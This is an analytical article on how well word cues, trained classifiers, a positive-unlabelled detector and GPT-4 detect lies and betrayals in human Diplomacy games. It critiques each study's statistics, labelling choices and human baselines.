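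The yes-or-no label creates another problem, because a player who thought a message had a 30% chance of being a lie would sensibly mark it truthful. The researchers adjusted how heavily their classifiers were penalised for mistakes on lies to get a better F1, but the players weren't asked to maximise theirs and might have scored higher if they had been more suspicious. If they had doubted 15% of truthful messages instead of 5.5%, with the same odds ratio of 4.4, they would have caught about 44% of the lies and scored a lie F1 of about 28. This is only a calculation, but it shows how much reluctance to accuse people, rather than an inability to spot lies, could have lowered their actual score of 22.5.

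In other ways the players had an advantage. They could compare what several countries had told them, they knew their own plans, and they could study the whole board. The classifier had the text of one conversation and, at most, the difference in the two countries' supply centres. We also can't rule out that some receivers labelled messages after the orders had revealed the truth, because the message files don't record when a receiver gave a label.

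The comparison between receivers and classifiers has another problem that changing the labelling would not remove. Senders wrote their lies to fool a particular person, whose hopes and worries they had often been discussing for weeks, rather than a program. If a classifier matches the receivers' score, it has done so with less information, but on lies that were in this respect easier for it to detect.

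The human baseline also comes from at most 14 people, because the two games had seven places each. If all 207 lies were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the players' recall would run from about 15% to 26%. They aren't independent, since a few players may have sent or believed many of them, so the real uncertainty is wider. A program that scores within a point or two of 22.5 on these messages hasn't clearly done better or worse than people.

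## Do liars and betrayers write differently?

Liars and betrayers do write differently, but only slightly. In Niculae and colleagues' 2015 study of betrayals, players who would later attack an ally wrote more cheerfully than players whose alliances lasted. In the 2020 corpus, messages that senders marked as lies were longer on average and used words such as "sincerely" more often. Both differences are averages over hundreds of messages, and neither would let a reader identify a particular lie.

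### Finding betrayals in the orders

Niculae and colleagues collected 249 finished games from two websites, with about 145,000 messages between players. More than half of the messages containing at least one sentence had five or more. Messages in the 2020 corpus are shorter, averaging 1.7 sentences by Velutharambath and Klinger's count.

The researchers had no record of what the players intended, so they identified alliances by mutual support and betrayals by the attacks that ended them. They ignored ambiguous moves, such as two armies colliding in an empty province, which can look hostile but is sometimes arranged by allies to keep the province empty. They also allowed no more than five seasons between friendly acts, because friendships can fade. They labeled the player who committed the first hostile act as the betrayer.

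Older alliances were less likely to end. Friendships two seasons old ended 35% of the time, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Differences between the messages of broken and lasting alliances could therefore be due to the alliances' age. To prevent this, the researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting alliance of similar length from a similar point in the game. They used only messages from before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

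The researchers conclude that their program detected signs that the victims had missed, but they never asked the victims for a prediction. They inferred trust from the victim's continued support. A player who foresaw an attack and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer, and one who had doubts but needed the alliance for another season would count as fooled. The researchers chose cases partly by the victims' failure, so that failure can't show that a program reads messages better than people do.

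### What changed before a betrayal

The researchers measured sixteen features of each player's messages and looked for imbalances between the two allies. The p-values below give the probability of seeing an imbalance at least that large if there were no true imbalance.

| Feature | How they measured it | Alliances that ended in betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Share of sentences that a program rated positive | Betrayer more positive than victim (p = 0.008) |
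| Planning | Words about the future, such as "next" and "thereafter" | Victim planned more (p = 0.03) |
| Politeness | A program's rating of each message | Betrayer slightly more polite (p = 0.09) |
| Number of messages | A count for each player | One ally wrote more than the other (p < 0.001) |
| Subjectivity | Phrases of opinion, accusation, suspicion and speculation | No significant difference from lasting alliances |

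They also counted requests, claims ("I believe"), premises ("because") and words that connect ideas. In the lasting alliances, they assigned the roles of betrayer and victim arbitrarily and found no such imbalances in sentiment, politeness or planning.

With sixteen features, about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for this. A common, strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.3%. The imbalance in the number of messages would still pass, as would a second result on sentiment, that betrayers were more positive than players in the same role in matched alliances (p = 0.001). The result for planning would not pass, and the result for politeness doesn't meet even the 5% threshold.

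Public accounts of the study nevertheless emphasized politeness. Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* reported in 2015 that excessively polite players were more likely to betray. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues' project page, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!* (2015), describes betrayers as "much more positive and polite" than their victims, although the paper calls the imbalance in politeness slight.

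According to the project page, the two allies write alike when the betrayal is four or more seasons away. Just before it, the betrayer becomes more positive but less polite, while the victim plans more. The betrayer may be trying to hide the coming attack by sounding positive. The planning has at least two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the messages which is right. A partner's constant plans might strain an alliance, or a player who has decided to leave might see no point in making any.

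### How well the cues predict a betrayal

In the first of two tests, a program predicted from one season of an alliance whether the alliance would end in betrayal. The researchers used 663 seasons from alliances that ended this way and 712 from alliances that lasted. They trained the program on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every part. They never split a game between training and testing.

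The program was right 57% of the time. Always answering "it will last" would be right 52% of the time, so using the cues added about 70 correct answers out of 1,375. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.14. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used cross-validation to choose the program's settings and describe no separate final test.

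The program used only the potential betrayer's messages. It was more likely to predict betrayal when messages had positive sentiment and more sentences, and less likely when they had planning, longer sentences, negative sentiment and connecting words.

In the second test, which used only alliances that eventually broke, the program had to distinguish the season just before the last friendly act from earlier ones. These final seasons made up 14% of the data. The program scored an F1 of 31 on them, compared with about 25 for flagging every season, and its Matthews coefficient was 0.17.

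Niculae and colleagues add that 39% of the false alarms came within two seasons of the last friendly act, but this isn't much evidence that some warning signs appear early. If 14% of seasons are final ones, each alliance supplied about seven seasons, and two of the six earlier ones would fall in that window. False alarms placed at random would therefore land there about a third of the time.

Both results beat chance by the researchers' tests, so the messages probably contain some information about betrayal. A player who acted on it would still very often be wrong about an ally's intentions.

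### The words in marked lies

Peskov and colleagues turned some of the 2015 features into eight word lists, which they called "harbingers" after the earlier paper's title. The lists cover claims, subjective words, premises, comparisons, contingency ("therefore", "unless"), expansion ("also", "instead"), references to the future, and other references to time. Sentiment and politeness have no separate lists. The researchers used the lists as features in a logistic regression, a simple model that learns how strongly each feature predicts a lie. They trained a second model on every word in the messages.

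Lies were more likely to contain subjective words and premises, while truthful messages contained more expansion phrases. The words "sincerely" and "frankly" were associated with lies. Truthful messages were more likely to include casual forms of address ("dude", "man"), words for sharing information ("fyi", "useful") and everyday references to time ("weekend", "morning").

The sincerity words appear in some of the corpus's best-known lies. In one, Italy told Germany how it would sound if it were lying, and added that it had "sincerely thought of us as partners". An honest player may have less reason to mention honesty. But Germany began a message that it marked truthful with "Okay full disclosure", then admitted to Italy that it had leaked a secret to England.

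Peskov and colleagues also say that words of apology are a sign of lying, but their examples are "accusation", "fallout" and "alternatives", none of which is an apology. The word "sorry" appears in both lies and truthful messages. One player lied in a message that began by apologising for a stab, while Italy truthfully told Germany, "Sorry, busy weekend here running around with bambinos."

The harbinger lists have a similar problem. Premises are associated with lies and expansion phrases with truth, but "moreover", "furthermore", "besides", "in addition", "for example" and "for instance" are on both lists, so each use of one counts as evidence for both a lie and a truth. This overlap makes it hard to give the categories much psychological meaning.

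Length is a simpler cue. Velutharambath and Klinger compared features across their 14 deception datasets. Of the features they list for Diplomacy, word count had the strongest correlation with lying, at 0.10, with longer messages more likely to be lies. Correlations with a rare outcome are small even when the groups differ noticeably. Only 5% of the messages were lies, so a correlation of 0.10 means that the average lie was almost half a standard deviation longer than the average truth.

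Lies were longer than truthful messages, although players named shorter messages as a sign of lying. The difference may have little to do with how liars write, because one false statement was enough to make a whole message a lie. A message with six statements therefore had more chances to count as a lie than one that just said "Thanks!" Longer messages also have more room for premises and opinions, which could partly explain why those appear more often in lies. Length wouldn't explain why expansion phrases appear less often in lies.

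In the Diplomacy messages, "I" correlated slightly with lying (0.05), while "he", "she" and "you" showed almost no relationship with it. These results don't support the theory that liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from what they say.

### Style or position on the board?

Some of the words that help distinguish lies from truth reflect the map more than the writer. Peskov and colleagues found that mentions of Budapest and Sevastopol were associated with lies and mentions of Berlin with truth, which they attribute to how contested the places are. Budapest belongs to Austria at the start and Sevastopol to Russia, and armies from several countries can soon threaten both. Players have more to gain from lying about a province they are fighting over, however they word the message. A detector for Diplomacy can use these place names, but they would not help in negotiations that don't involve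 those places.

The word "support" is also routine in Diplomacy, since honest allies arrange support all the time. It stood out among the lies that both the receiver and the best classifier caught, and words for moves were common in the keyword sort by Wongkamjan and colleagues, but both comparisons covered only lies. Without the same count for truthful messages, we can't say whether the word is a sign of lying.

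The same sorting found few lies containing "trust" or "friend". It undercounts such words, because it put messages containing both "support" and "trust" in the group about moves. Still, most lies don't mention trust or friendship, so even a very reliable cue based on these words would miss most of them.

A player's position on the board could also explain some of the 2015 results. Niculae and colleagues left the map out of their model because they wanted to study language, and they matched alliances on age and timing but not on how well each player was doing. A player who is winning may be both more cheerful and better placed to attack an ally. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support from other games. It used a language model to label eight negotiating tactics in messages between people. Players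 who used more rapport, compliments and reassurance tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20. This is a reason to check players' positions before treating cheerfulness as a sign of deceit, though it doesn't show that success made the betrayers cheerful.

### How much can about 600 lies show?

The word weights come from the 591 marked lies in the nine training games. Many of the suggestive words are probably rare, and Peskov and colleagues name them without giving their weights or margins of error.

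If a word unrelated to lying appears in 20 training messages, about one of those messages should be a lie, given the base rate of 4.5%. But about six in every hundred such words will appear in three or more lies by chance, at least three times the expected number. A model that uses every word in the corpus will pick up many of these chance associations.

The actual risk is higher because one player's habits could give a word its weight, whether that player is a prolific liar who often writes "frankly" or an honest player who calls everybody "dude". I would trust the length difference most, then the broad tendencies, and individual words least.

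### A betrayer need not be lying

The two studies also used different labels. Niculae and colleagues labelled whole alliances, so every message the betrayer sent counts as a betrayer's, even an honest one sent years before the attack. Peskov and colleagues labelled single messages, including lies to people who had never been allies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues noted in their 2024 study of CICERO that a player can also prepare a betrayal with misleading messages that aren't outright lies. A cue could therefore predict betrayal without predicting which messages are marked as lies, or the reverse. After each game in the 2020 study, Peskov and colleagues asked players whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them. Those answers could be used to link betrayals to marked lies, but the paper doesn't report such an analysis.

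### Has anyone found the same cues again?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 analysis on a new set of alliances. The closest substitute is a comparison of the two corpora, though the researchers often measured similar ideas in different ways.

| Cue | Betrayers in the 2015 study | Marked lies in the 2020 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | More | Not reported |
| Politeness | Slightly more overall, less just before the attack | Not reported |
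| Words about the future | Fewer | Almost no difference |
| Subjective words | No significant difference overall | More |
| Expansion phrases | Fewer | Fewer |
| Length | More sentences per message, but shorter sentences | Longer messages |

Expansion phrases are the best candidate for a repeated finding, although the overlapping word lists weaken the evidence. The findings on length agree only in part, and the way players labelled messages may explain the 2020 result. Positive sentiment, the cue with the best evidence in 2015, still needs to be tested properly on messages marked as lies.

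Velutharambath and Klinger found no cue that worked consistently across all their datasets. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger reached a similar conclusion using new collections of English and German arguments in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025).

One hint that receivers notice friendliness comes from *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023), which trained programs to recognise negotiating strategies and applied them to the 2020 corpus. Receivers were less likely to believe friendly messages and messages about the sender's own plans, after controlling for conversation length and differences between games. This result is about suspicion, not lying, and the strategies predicted individual receivers' judgements poorly.

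## How much do earlier messages and the state of the game help a classifier?

Earlier messages and the state of the game both seem to help a little. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues trained several classifiers on their corpus, giving some the earlier messages in the conversation and some the score gap, which is the sender's supply centres minus the receiver's. The best classifier had both and reached a macro F1 of 57.2, just below the players' 58.1. Earlier messages added 2.0 points and the score gap another 1.4. But the test set has only 207 lies, and catching about six more would also have added 1.4 points.

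### From word lists to whole conversations

The two simplest classifiers are logistic regressions. They give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and turn the total into a probability:

probability of a lie = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled messages as well as possible. One version used the eight "harbinger" word lists as its features, and the other had a weight for every word in the training messages. Neither version uses word order, so "I'll support you against France" and "I'll support France against you" have identical features in both.

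The next model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), does use word order. It processes a message one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. During training, it learns how much of the old memory to keep and how much of each new word to add. After the last word, it uses the memory to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

The researchers stacked one LSTM on another to include earlier messages. The lower one turns each message into a list of numbers, and the upper one processes those lists in order. The model's prediction for the tenth message can therefore use the previous nine, but not later ones. In one test conversation, France told Austria, "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance." Austria believed this lie, and the single-message LSTM also classified it as truthful. The conversation model, whose input also included an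 earlier question about whether Austria and Turkey were working together, correctly classified it as a lie.

The researchers also tried adding BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. BERT represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it, so "support" gets different numbers in "support my attack" and "thanks for your support". A classifier that starts from BERT doesn't have to learn English from about 13,000 Diplomacy messages alone.

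The first two columns of scores below are published. The last two are estimates calculated from those scores, except for the 38 and 42 lies caught, which are published counts.

| Classifier | Macro F1 | Lie F1 | Lies caught (of 207) | False alarms (of 2,268 truths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "truthful" | 47.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word lists | 52.8 | 24.6 | about 120 | about 670 |
| Word lists + score gap | 52.9 | 23.7 | about 110 | about 620 |
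| All words | 54.3 | 19.1 | about 54 | about 310 |
| All words + score gap | 54.9 | 20.2 | about 58 | about 310 |
| LSTM, one message | 53.8 | 13.7 | about 22 | about 100 |
| LSTM, conversation | 55.8 | 19.2 | about 41 | about 180 |
| Conversation + BERT | 52.7 | 13.5 | about 29 | about 190 |
| Conversation + score gap | 57.2 | 20.9 | 38 | about 120 |
| Conversation + score gap + BERT | 56.1 | 27.0 | about 113 | about 510 |
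| Players | 58.1 | 22.5 | 42 | about 124 |

Which classifier is best depends on the measure. The conversation model with the score gap has the highest macro F1, and Peskov and colleagues describe it as approaching human performance. The version with BERT and the plain word lists both beat that model and the players on lie F1. These two classifiers caught more than half the lies, but only by flagging a quarter to a third of all messages.

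The single-message LSTM has a lower lie F1 than a program that calls every message a lie, which would score 15.4. Its F1 is low because it flagged very few messages, but about 19% of those it flagged were lies, more than twice the base rate of 8.4%.

Given the whole conversation, the LSTM caught nearly twice as many lies but also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 19%. Much of the gain in F1 may therefore have come from flagging more messages, which makes the benefit of earlier messages harder to judge. The lie about Russia and Turkey shows that context can expose a particular lie, but the totals don't show that context made the model's flags more reliable.

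BERT lowered macro F1 both with and without the score gap, though it raised lie F1 by six points when the score gap was included. The researchers saw no notable improvement and thought the training data was probably too small.

### Why missing a lie had to cost more

The nine training games contain 12,541 truthful messages and 591 lies, a ratio of about 21 to 1. A program that learns from them can avoid most mistakes by calling everything truthful. Velutharambath and Klinger trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, on the Diplomacy messages with default settings and did not correct for the rarity of lies. It classified 95% of messages correctly but had a lie F1 of 0. They suggest repeating examples of the rarer class in training as a possible remedy.

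Peskov and colleagues instead made mistakes on lies more costly during training. In the usual way of doing this, the penalty for each message depends on *p*, the probability of a lie that the model gives it:

penalty for a lie = −*w* × log(*p*)

penalty for a truthful message = −log(1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1, lies and truthful messages count equally. If *w* is 10, each lie counts as much as ten truthful messages, and the model does best by labeling a message a lie whenever the real chance that it is one is above 1 in 11. A larger weight therefore leads a model to label more messages as lies, even if it is no better at telling lies from truths.

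The researchers chose the weight that gave the best F1, and they had one game set aside for tuning such settings. That game had at most 89 lies, even by the higher published count for the corpus. A few unusual messages could have changed which weight was best, which may partly explain why some classifiers flagged about 800 messages and others about 120. The classifiers may differ in how readily their settings led them to flag messages, as well as in what information they had.

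### What the score gap adds

Peskov and colleagues included the score gap because a stronger player may feel freer to lie to a weaker one. Weaker players might instead lie more, since a player close to elimination may have little to lose. The researchers report how including the gap changed the classifiers' scores, but not whether stronger or weaker players lied more.

They tested four classifiers with and without the score gap, and macro F1 rose each time.

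| Classifier | Macro F1 without gap | With gap | Change | Change in lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| All words | 54.3 | 54.9 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Conversation | 55.8 | 57.2 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Conversation + BERT | 52.7 | 56.1 | +3.4 | +13.5 |

The score gap made almost no difference to the two logistic regressions. In the conversation model without BERT, it seems to have reduced false alarms from about 180 to 120 and the number of lies caught by about three. About 24% of the model's flags were correct, up from 19%. This is better evidence of an improvement than the gain from earlier messages, because the model didn't achieve it by flagging more messages.

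The BERT version gained the most from adding the score gap, but it also started from the lowest macro F1 of the four. Without the score gap, the conversation model did worse with BERT than without it, so a bad training run may explain part of the gain.

The score gap also leaves out most of what a player sees on the board. Two countries with five centres each have a gap of zero whether their armies face each other across a border or are on opposite sides of Europe. The gap is the same for every message one player sends another in a season, so it can't help a classifier tell which of those messages are lies. At best, it can show that one player is more likely to be lying to another at that stage of the game.

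The conversation between Russia and Turkey on the University of Maryland's page shows that a player's lead in supply centres may reveal little about whether a message is a lie. Russia told both of its lies in spring 1901, when it had one more centre than Turkey, but it had the same lead when it sent its next three messages, which were all truthful. Later, when Russia was seven centres ahead, it sent a sincere apology. A rule that stronger players lie more would have wrongly marked that apology as a lie.

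### How much can two games show?

If the 2,475 test messages were independent, the macro F1 of 57.2 would have a margin of error of about three points. That range includes the players' 58.1 and the conversation model's 55.8 without the score gap. Comparing two classifiers on the same messages removes some of this uncertainty, but how much depends on how often they flag the same messages, which the published totals don't show.

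The score gap raised macro F1 in all four comparisons, but all four used the same two games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different games. If the most prolific liars in those two games happened to be winning, and the classifiers had learned from the training games that stronger players lie more, the gap would help every classifier. The same rule could hurt them all in games where the main liars were losing. For this question, the effective sample size is closer to the 14 countries in the two games than to the 207 lies.

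Training adds another source of chance. Neural networks usually start from random numbers, so training the same one twice can give different scores. Peskov and colleagues report one score per classifier, but *PU-Lie*, a 2025 paper on another detector for this corpus, reports results from five runs. The standard deviation for most of its models was about one point of macro F1, nearly as large as the 1.4 points that the score gap added to the conversation model.

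Scores also depend on which messages are in the test. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) tested what it considered the best 2020 classifier on the 915 messages sent to or from the winner of one test game. The classifier scored a macro F1 of 60.7 and a lie F1 of 31.8 on these messages, while the players who received them scored 55.6 and 24.7. On the full test, the classifier had scored slightly below the players. The selection probably has fewer than 50 lies, judging by the score of the paper's random baseline.

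I think it's fair to describe the best 2020 classifier as about as good as the players. It's plausible but unproven that knowing the score gap helps a classifier. The twelve games form 66 possible test pairs, and repeating the comparison with different pairs would be a better check than any further calculation on the two games used here.

### Do the classifier and the players catch the same lies?

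The receivers and the conversation model with the score gap mostly caught different lies. The receivers caught 42 and the model caught 38, but only ten of these were the same. If the two had caught lies independently, we would expect about eight in common.

Peskov and colleagues also report that the players and the model both judged the same 2,055 of the 2,475 messages correctly. We can use this count to estimate how often both mistook the same truthful message for a lie.

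| Who flagged the message | Lies | Truthful messages | Share that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | about 20 | 33% |
| Receiver only | 32 | about 104 | 24% |
| Classifier only | 28 | about 99 | 22% |
| Neither | 137 | 2,045 | 6% |

When the classifier flagged a message as a lie, it was right about as often as players were when they suspected one. Messages that both flagged were more likely to be lies than messages that only one flagged, but two out of three were still truthful.

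If a message had counted as a lie whenever the player or the classifier flagged it, the pair would have caught 70 lies with 223 false alarms, for a lie F1 of 28 and a macro F1 of 60. That is better than either does alone, but most of the gain comes from calling more messages lies. A player who was just as good at telling lies from truths and raised 223 false alarms without the classifier would have caught about 67 lies.

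The 137 lies that neither the players nor the model caught include some ordinary messages. Peskov and colleagues note that neither flagged any message containing the word "true", such as "idk if it's true just letting u know since were allies". The sender passes on a rumour without vouching for it, and neither the wording nor the score gap gives much reason to doubt the message.

### Can a classifier predict suspicion?

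Peskov and colleagues also trained the same classifiers on the receivers' labels, to predict which messages would arouse suspicion, which was harder. The conversation model without the score gap had the best macro F1, 54.3. The best lie F1, which here measures success on messages that receivers marked as lies, was 15.5, compared with about 12.6 for a program that predicted suspicion every time.

Earlier messages made little difference, raising the LSTM's macro F1 from 53.8 to 54.3. Adding the score gap lowered it to 53.3 and barely helped the classifier that used all words. If the gap does help predict who is lying, these results would suggest that players didn't use it when deciding whom to suspect, but the differences are too small to establish that.

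Receivers had reasons for suspicion that were not in the classifier's input, such as what a third player had told them. A program trained on these labels would also have to predict which jokes receivers marked as lies.

### Treating truthful messages as unlabelled

The detector in *PU-Lie* has a macro F1 of 60, higher than any of the 2020 classifiers, although it seems to judge each message without reading the earlier ones. "PU" stands for positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which only some examples of one class are labelled. For instance, a bank might know that certain transactions were fraudulent without having checked the others.

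The detector combines three kinds of information about each message:

- BERT's representation of the text, which stays fixed during training
- measures of language, including pronouns, hedging words, assertiveness and sentiment
- facts about the game, including the season, the score gap and the countries involved

A small network processes the language and game features, and a final layer combines its output with BERT's to give the message one score. Training adjusts only 1,345 parameters, more than half of which are weights on the 768 values that BERT produces. That count excludes BERT's own parameters, more than 100 million of them, and BERT still has to run on every message.

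The paper names the method and sets the share of lies at 0.05, but it doesn't write out the formula. The standard version begins with the average penalty, or risk, that we would like a detector to minimise:

risk = 0.05 × *A* + 0.95 × *B*

*A* is the average penalty on lies for not answering "lie", and *B* is the average penalty on truthful messages for not answering "truthful". Without any messages known to be truthful, we can't calculate *B*. We can calculate *U*, the average penalty on unlabelled messages for not answering "truthful". If 5% of the unlabelled messages are lies, then

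*U* = 0.05 × *C* + 0.95 × *B*

where *C* is the average penalty on known lies for not answering "truthful". Rearranging this gives 0.95 × *B* = *U* − 0.05 × *C*, and so

risk = 0.05 × *A* + *U* − 0.05 × *C*

The last term corrects for the lies among the unlabelled messages. Without it, the detector would learn to classify those lies as truthful.

This is a sensible solution when truthful labels are ambiguous or missing, which the paper says is often the case in such settings. The Diplomacy corpus doesn't seem to have that problem. Senders marked every message, and according to Hugging Face's description of the files, only receiver labels can be missing.

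Some "truthful" labels may still be wrong, because players may have marked half-truths as truthful or been unwilling to admit to a lie. But the formula needs a realistic estimate of how many lies are hidden. If the unlabelled group contained only messages marked truthful, a share of 0.05 would mean about 630 unmarked lies in the nine training games, more than the 591 that players marked. If the group contained every message, 0.05 would be close to the share that players marked, so using it would mean treating nearly all their labels as correct.

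In theory, the positive-unlabelled method should do little to help the detector find lies, whichever messages the unlabelled group contains. With the usual logistic penalty and unlimited data, ordinary training would give a message with a 20% chance of being a lie a score of 20%. The positive-unlabelled method would give it 20% if the unlabelled group contained every message, and about 24% if it contained only messages marked truthful. Either way, the messages would stay in the same order from least to most suspicious. The results could differ with only a few hundred lies, but the paper doesn't test the same detector with an ordinary penalty, so we can't tell whether the method helped.

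### Where did the extra points come from?

One possible source is the cut-off, the score above which the program calls a message a lie. The researchers compared precision and recall at different cut-offs and chose one to catch more lies, but they describe doing this only for their own detector. The cut-off can matter a lot when lies are rare. RoBERTa's lie F1 of 0 means it caught none of the lies at the cut-off used, but its scores might still have ranked the lies above most truthful messages.

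The paper also doesn't report which messages the researchers used to choose the cut-off. If they used the test messages, the score of 60 is too high, because they chose the cut-off to suit those particular lies. The paper doesn't report which games were in the test set either, so a direct comparison with the 2020 score of 57.2 is unreliable.

The other models in *PU-Lie* scored as follows.

| Model | Macro F1 | Training rounds |
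|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 39.0 | not given |
| BERT + "power embeddings" + LSTM | 49.0 | 10 |
| Network linking players and messages | 50.0 | 10 |
| BERT + LSTM, with lies repeated in training | 51.0 | 10 |
| BERT + language and game features + LSTM | 54.5 | 25 |
| BERT + game features + LSTM | 54.7 | 25 |
| *PU-Lie* detector | 60.0 | 25 |

These results don't establish the researchers' conclusions that game features helped and that "power embeddings", which represent a player's strategic dominance, hurt. The table has no plain BERT and LSTM model for comparison. The closest model was trained on data in which lies were repeated, and it ran for only 10 rounds, while the models with game features ran for 25. The game features also include the score gap, which also measures one player's strength relative to another. The "power embeddings" might have scored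 lower because of how the researchers encoded the information or because of the shorter training.

They also say that adding language features to the game features improved performance slightly, but the score fell from 54.7 to 54.5, a difference too small to show that the language features helped or hurt. They didn't test the final detector with any features removed, so the results don't show how much it relied on the state of the game.

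Some of the comparison models were weak, too. Logistic regression scored 39.0, lower than a program that calls every message truthful would score, whereas Peskov and colleagues' logistic regression on all words had scored 54.3. The large lead over the comparison models would be more impressive if they had all been well tuned.

### What a macro F1 of 60 leaves out

*PU-Lie* argues that catching lies matters more than recognising truthful messages, but it reports only macro F1, which gives the two equal weight. Two very different detectors could both score 60 on the 2020 test messages:

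| Detector | Messages flagged | Lies caught | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 110 | 40 | 36% | 19% | 25 | 60 |
| Suspicious | 495 | 110 | 22% | 53% | 31 | 60 |

The cautious detector would give a player few warnings and miss four out of five lies. The suspicious one would flag more than half the lies, but the player would have to doubt a fifth of all their messages.

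Two of the 2020 classifiers, the word lists and the conversation model with BERT, had almost the same macro F1 scores (52.8 and 52.7), but the word lists caught about 120 lies and the BERT model about 29. Their lie F1 scores, 24.6 and 13.5, show the difference, and the numbers of lies caught and false alarms would show it more clearly. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the 2025 paper's detector is more like the word lists or the BERT model.

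## Can large language models spot the lies by reading the messages?

There seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 frontier model on this corpus, so we don't know how well current models would do. The fullest evidence is in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, which covers 2023 models. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a slightly lower lie F1 than the receivers. It did better than the receivers when it revised another model's answer using written comments. But its prompts included the orders that players gave after sending their messages, and no receiver had seen those orders.

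### Propose, comment, revise

The researchers, at Princeton University, gave the models instructions but no labelled examples to learn from. They used three stages.

1. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, received one pair of players' messages from a single season. It also received a summary of the rules, each country's territories, a list of what bordered them, and every country's orders for that season. It had to list the messages that were lies and give its reasons.
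2. A commenter read the same material and GPT-3's answer, then wrote feedback without seeing the senders' labels. The commenter was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or one of three expert players who compete in tournaments.
3. GPT-4 read everything, including one commenter's feedback, and decided which messages it still considered lies. It was free to reject the feedback.

The paper used the same test set as it did for the 2020 classifier, which was 915 messages to and from the winner of one game. They probably include about 45 lies. The researchers split the messages into 102 conversations, averaging nine messages each.

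The scores below for the receivers and the 2020 classifier are published. The others are estimates calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

| Who judged the messages | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | about 22 | about 57 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's comments, average of three experts | about 20 | about 57 |
| GPT-4 with the most helpful expert's comments | about 23 | about 59 |
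| GPT-4 with GPT-3.5's comments | about 28 | about 59 |
| GPT-4 with GPT-4's comments | about 30 | about 61 |
| Receivers | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Supervised LSTM from 2020 | 31.8 | 60.7 |

The paper's main result is a 39% improvement in lie F1, from about 22 for GPT-4 alone to about 30 with GPT-4's comments. The higher score is roughly level with that of the 2020 classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled messages.

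If the researchers calculated both F1 scores in the usual way, we estimate that GPT-4 caught about 20 of the 45 or so lies without its own comments and about 29 with them. The comments seem to have helped it find more lies without adding false alarms, which stayed just under 120. But even with the comments, about four out of five messages it flagged were not lies.

The same calculation gives an implausible result for the receivers. Their two scores imply that they suspected more than 230 of these 915 messages, but receivers suspected only about 166 messages in the whole two-game test. The researchers may have counted missing receiver labels as suspicions, which would make 24.7 an unreliable human baseline. They may also have calculated macro F1 differently, in which case the estimates for GPT-4 are wrong too.

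### A right answer for a weak reason

In one conversation from spring 1902, France told England that Germany was offering to send its fleet from Holland to the North Sea if France left Munich. France added, "Probably a lie, but thought I'd mention it." The two then discussed spreading false rumours about Russia, and France wrote that Russia was moving to Silesia, then added "wink, wink".

GPT-3 flagged only the winking message as a lie, because the orders showed Russia's army staying in Warsaw. One expert explained that France meant the rumour for Germany and wasn't trying to fool England, but thought the message looked like a lie anyway. GPT-4 also flagged the winking message, along with France's first message as a possible lie. France had marked that first message as a lie, but GPT-3 and the expert both missed it.

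GPT-4's reason was that Germany had ordered its fleet in Holland to Belgium instead of the North Sea. But France had only reported an offer that depended on France leaving Munich, and had said the offer was probably insincere. It hadn't predicted where the fleet would go. Germany's order is just as consistent with a real offer that was never carried out as with one that France made up. England could have learned more by asking Germany. The scoring counted only the message numbers, so GPT-4 got full credit here.

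### The models saw what happened next

If England promised to support Germany in Burgundy and then used the army in Belgium for something else, the prompt would contain both the promise and the order that broke it. A model could flag the promise as a lie by comparing the two, without noticing anything suspicious in the message. The paper states that the prompts included the orders, but it doesn't discuss the advantage this gave the models over the receivers and the LSTM.

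The models also read a whole season's conversation before judging any message in it, so they could use later replies. But they had less information in other ways, because they didn't see the pair's messages from earlier seasons, where a player might have broken a promise, or what either player was telling anyone else.

Giving GPT-3 the orders didn't always help. One expert listed its common mistakes, and several came from misreading the orders. GPT-3 sometimes treated a failed attempt to take a supply centre as proof that the player had lied about trying. It also got wrong where units were and which territories bordered each other, although the prompt contained both. In one case, France thanked Italy for keeping armies out of Piedmont. GPT-3 labelled this a lie because France had moved an army from Burgundy to Munich, which has nothing to do with Piedmont.

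The researchers didn't repeat the test without the orders, so we can't tell how much of any score depended on them. Even with the orders, GPT-4 alone had a lower lie F1 than the published figure for receivers. The study tests how well models find lies after a season is over, but a player who wants a warning needs it before the orders are due.

### Did GPT-4 really beat the experts?

GPT-4's comments raised lie F1 to 29% above the score with the best expert's comments. The experts also had the orders, so the comparison is fair in that respect. On average, GPT-4's lie F1 was slightly lower with the experts' comments than without them.

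This doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than the experts at finding lies, because nobody asked the experts to list the lies themselves. They commented on GPT-3's answers, and GPT-4 decided what to do with the comments.

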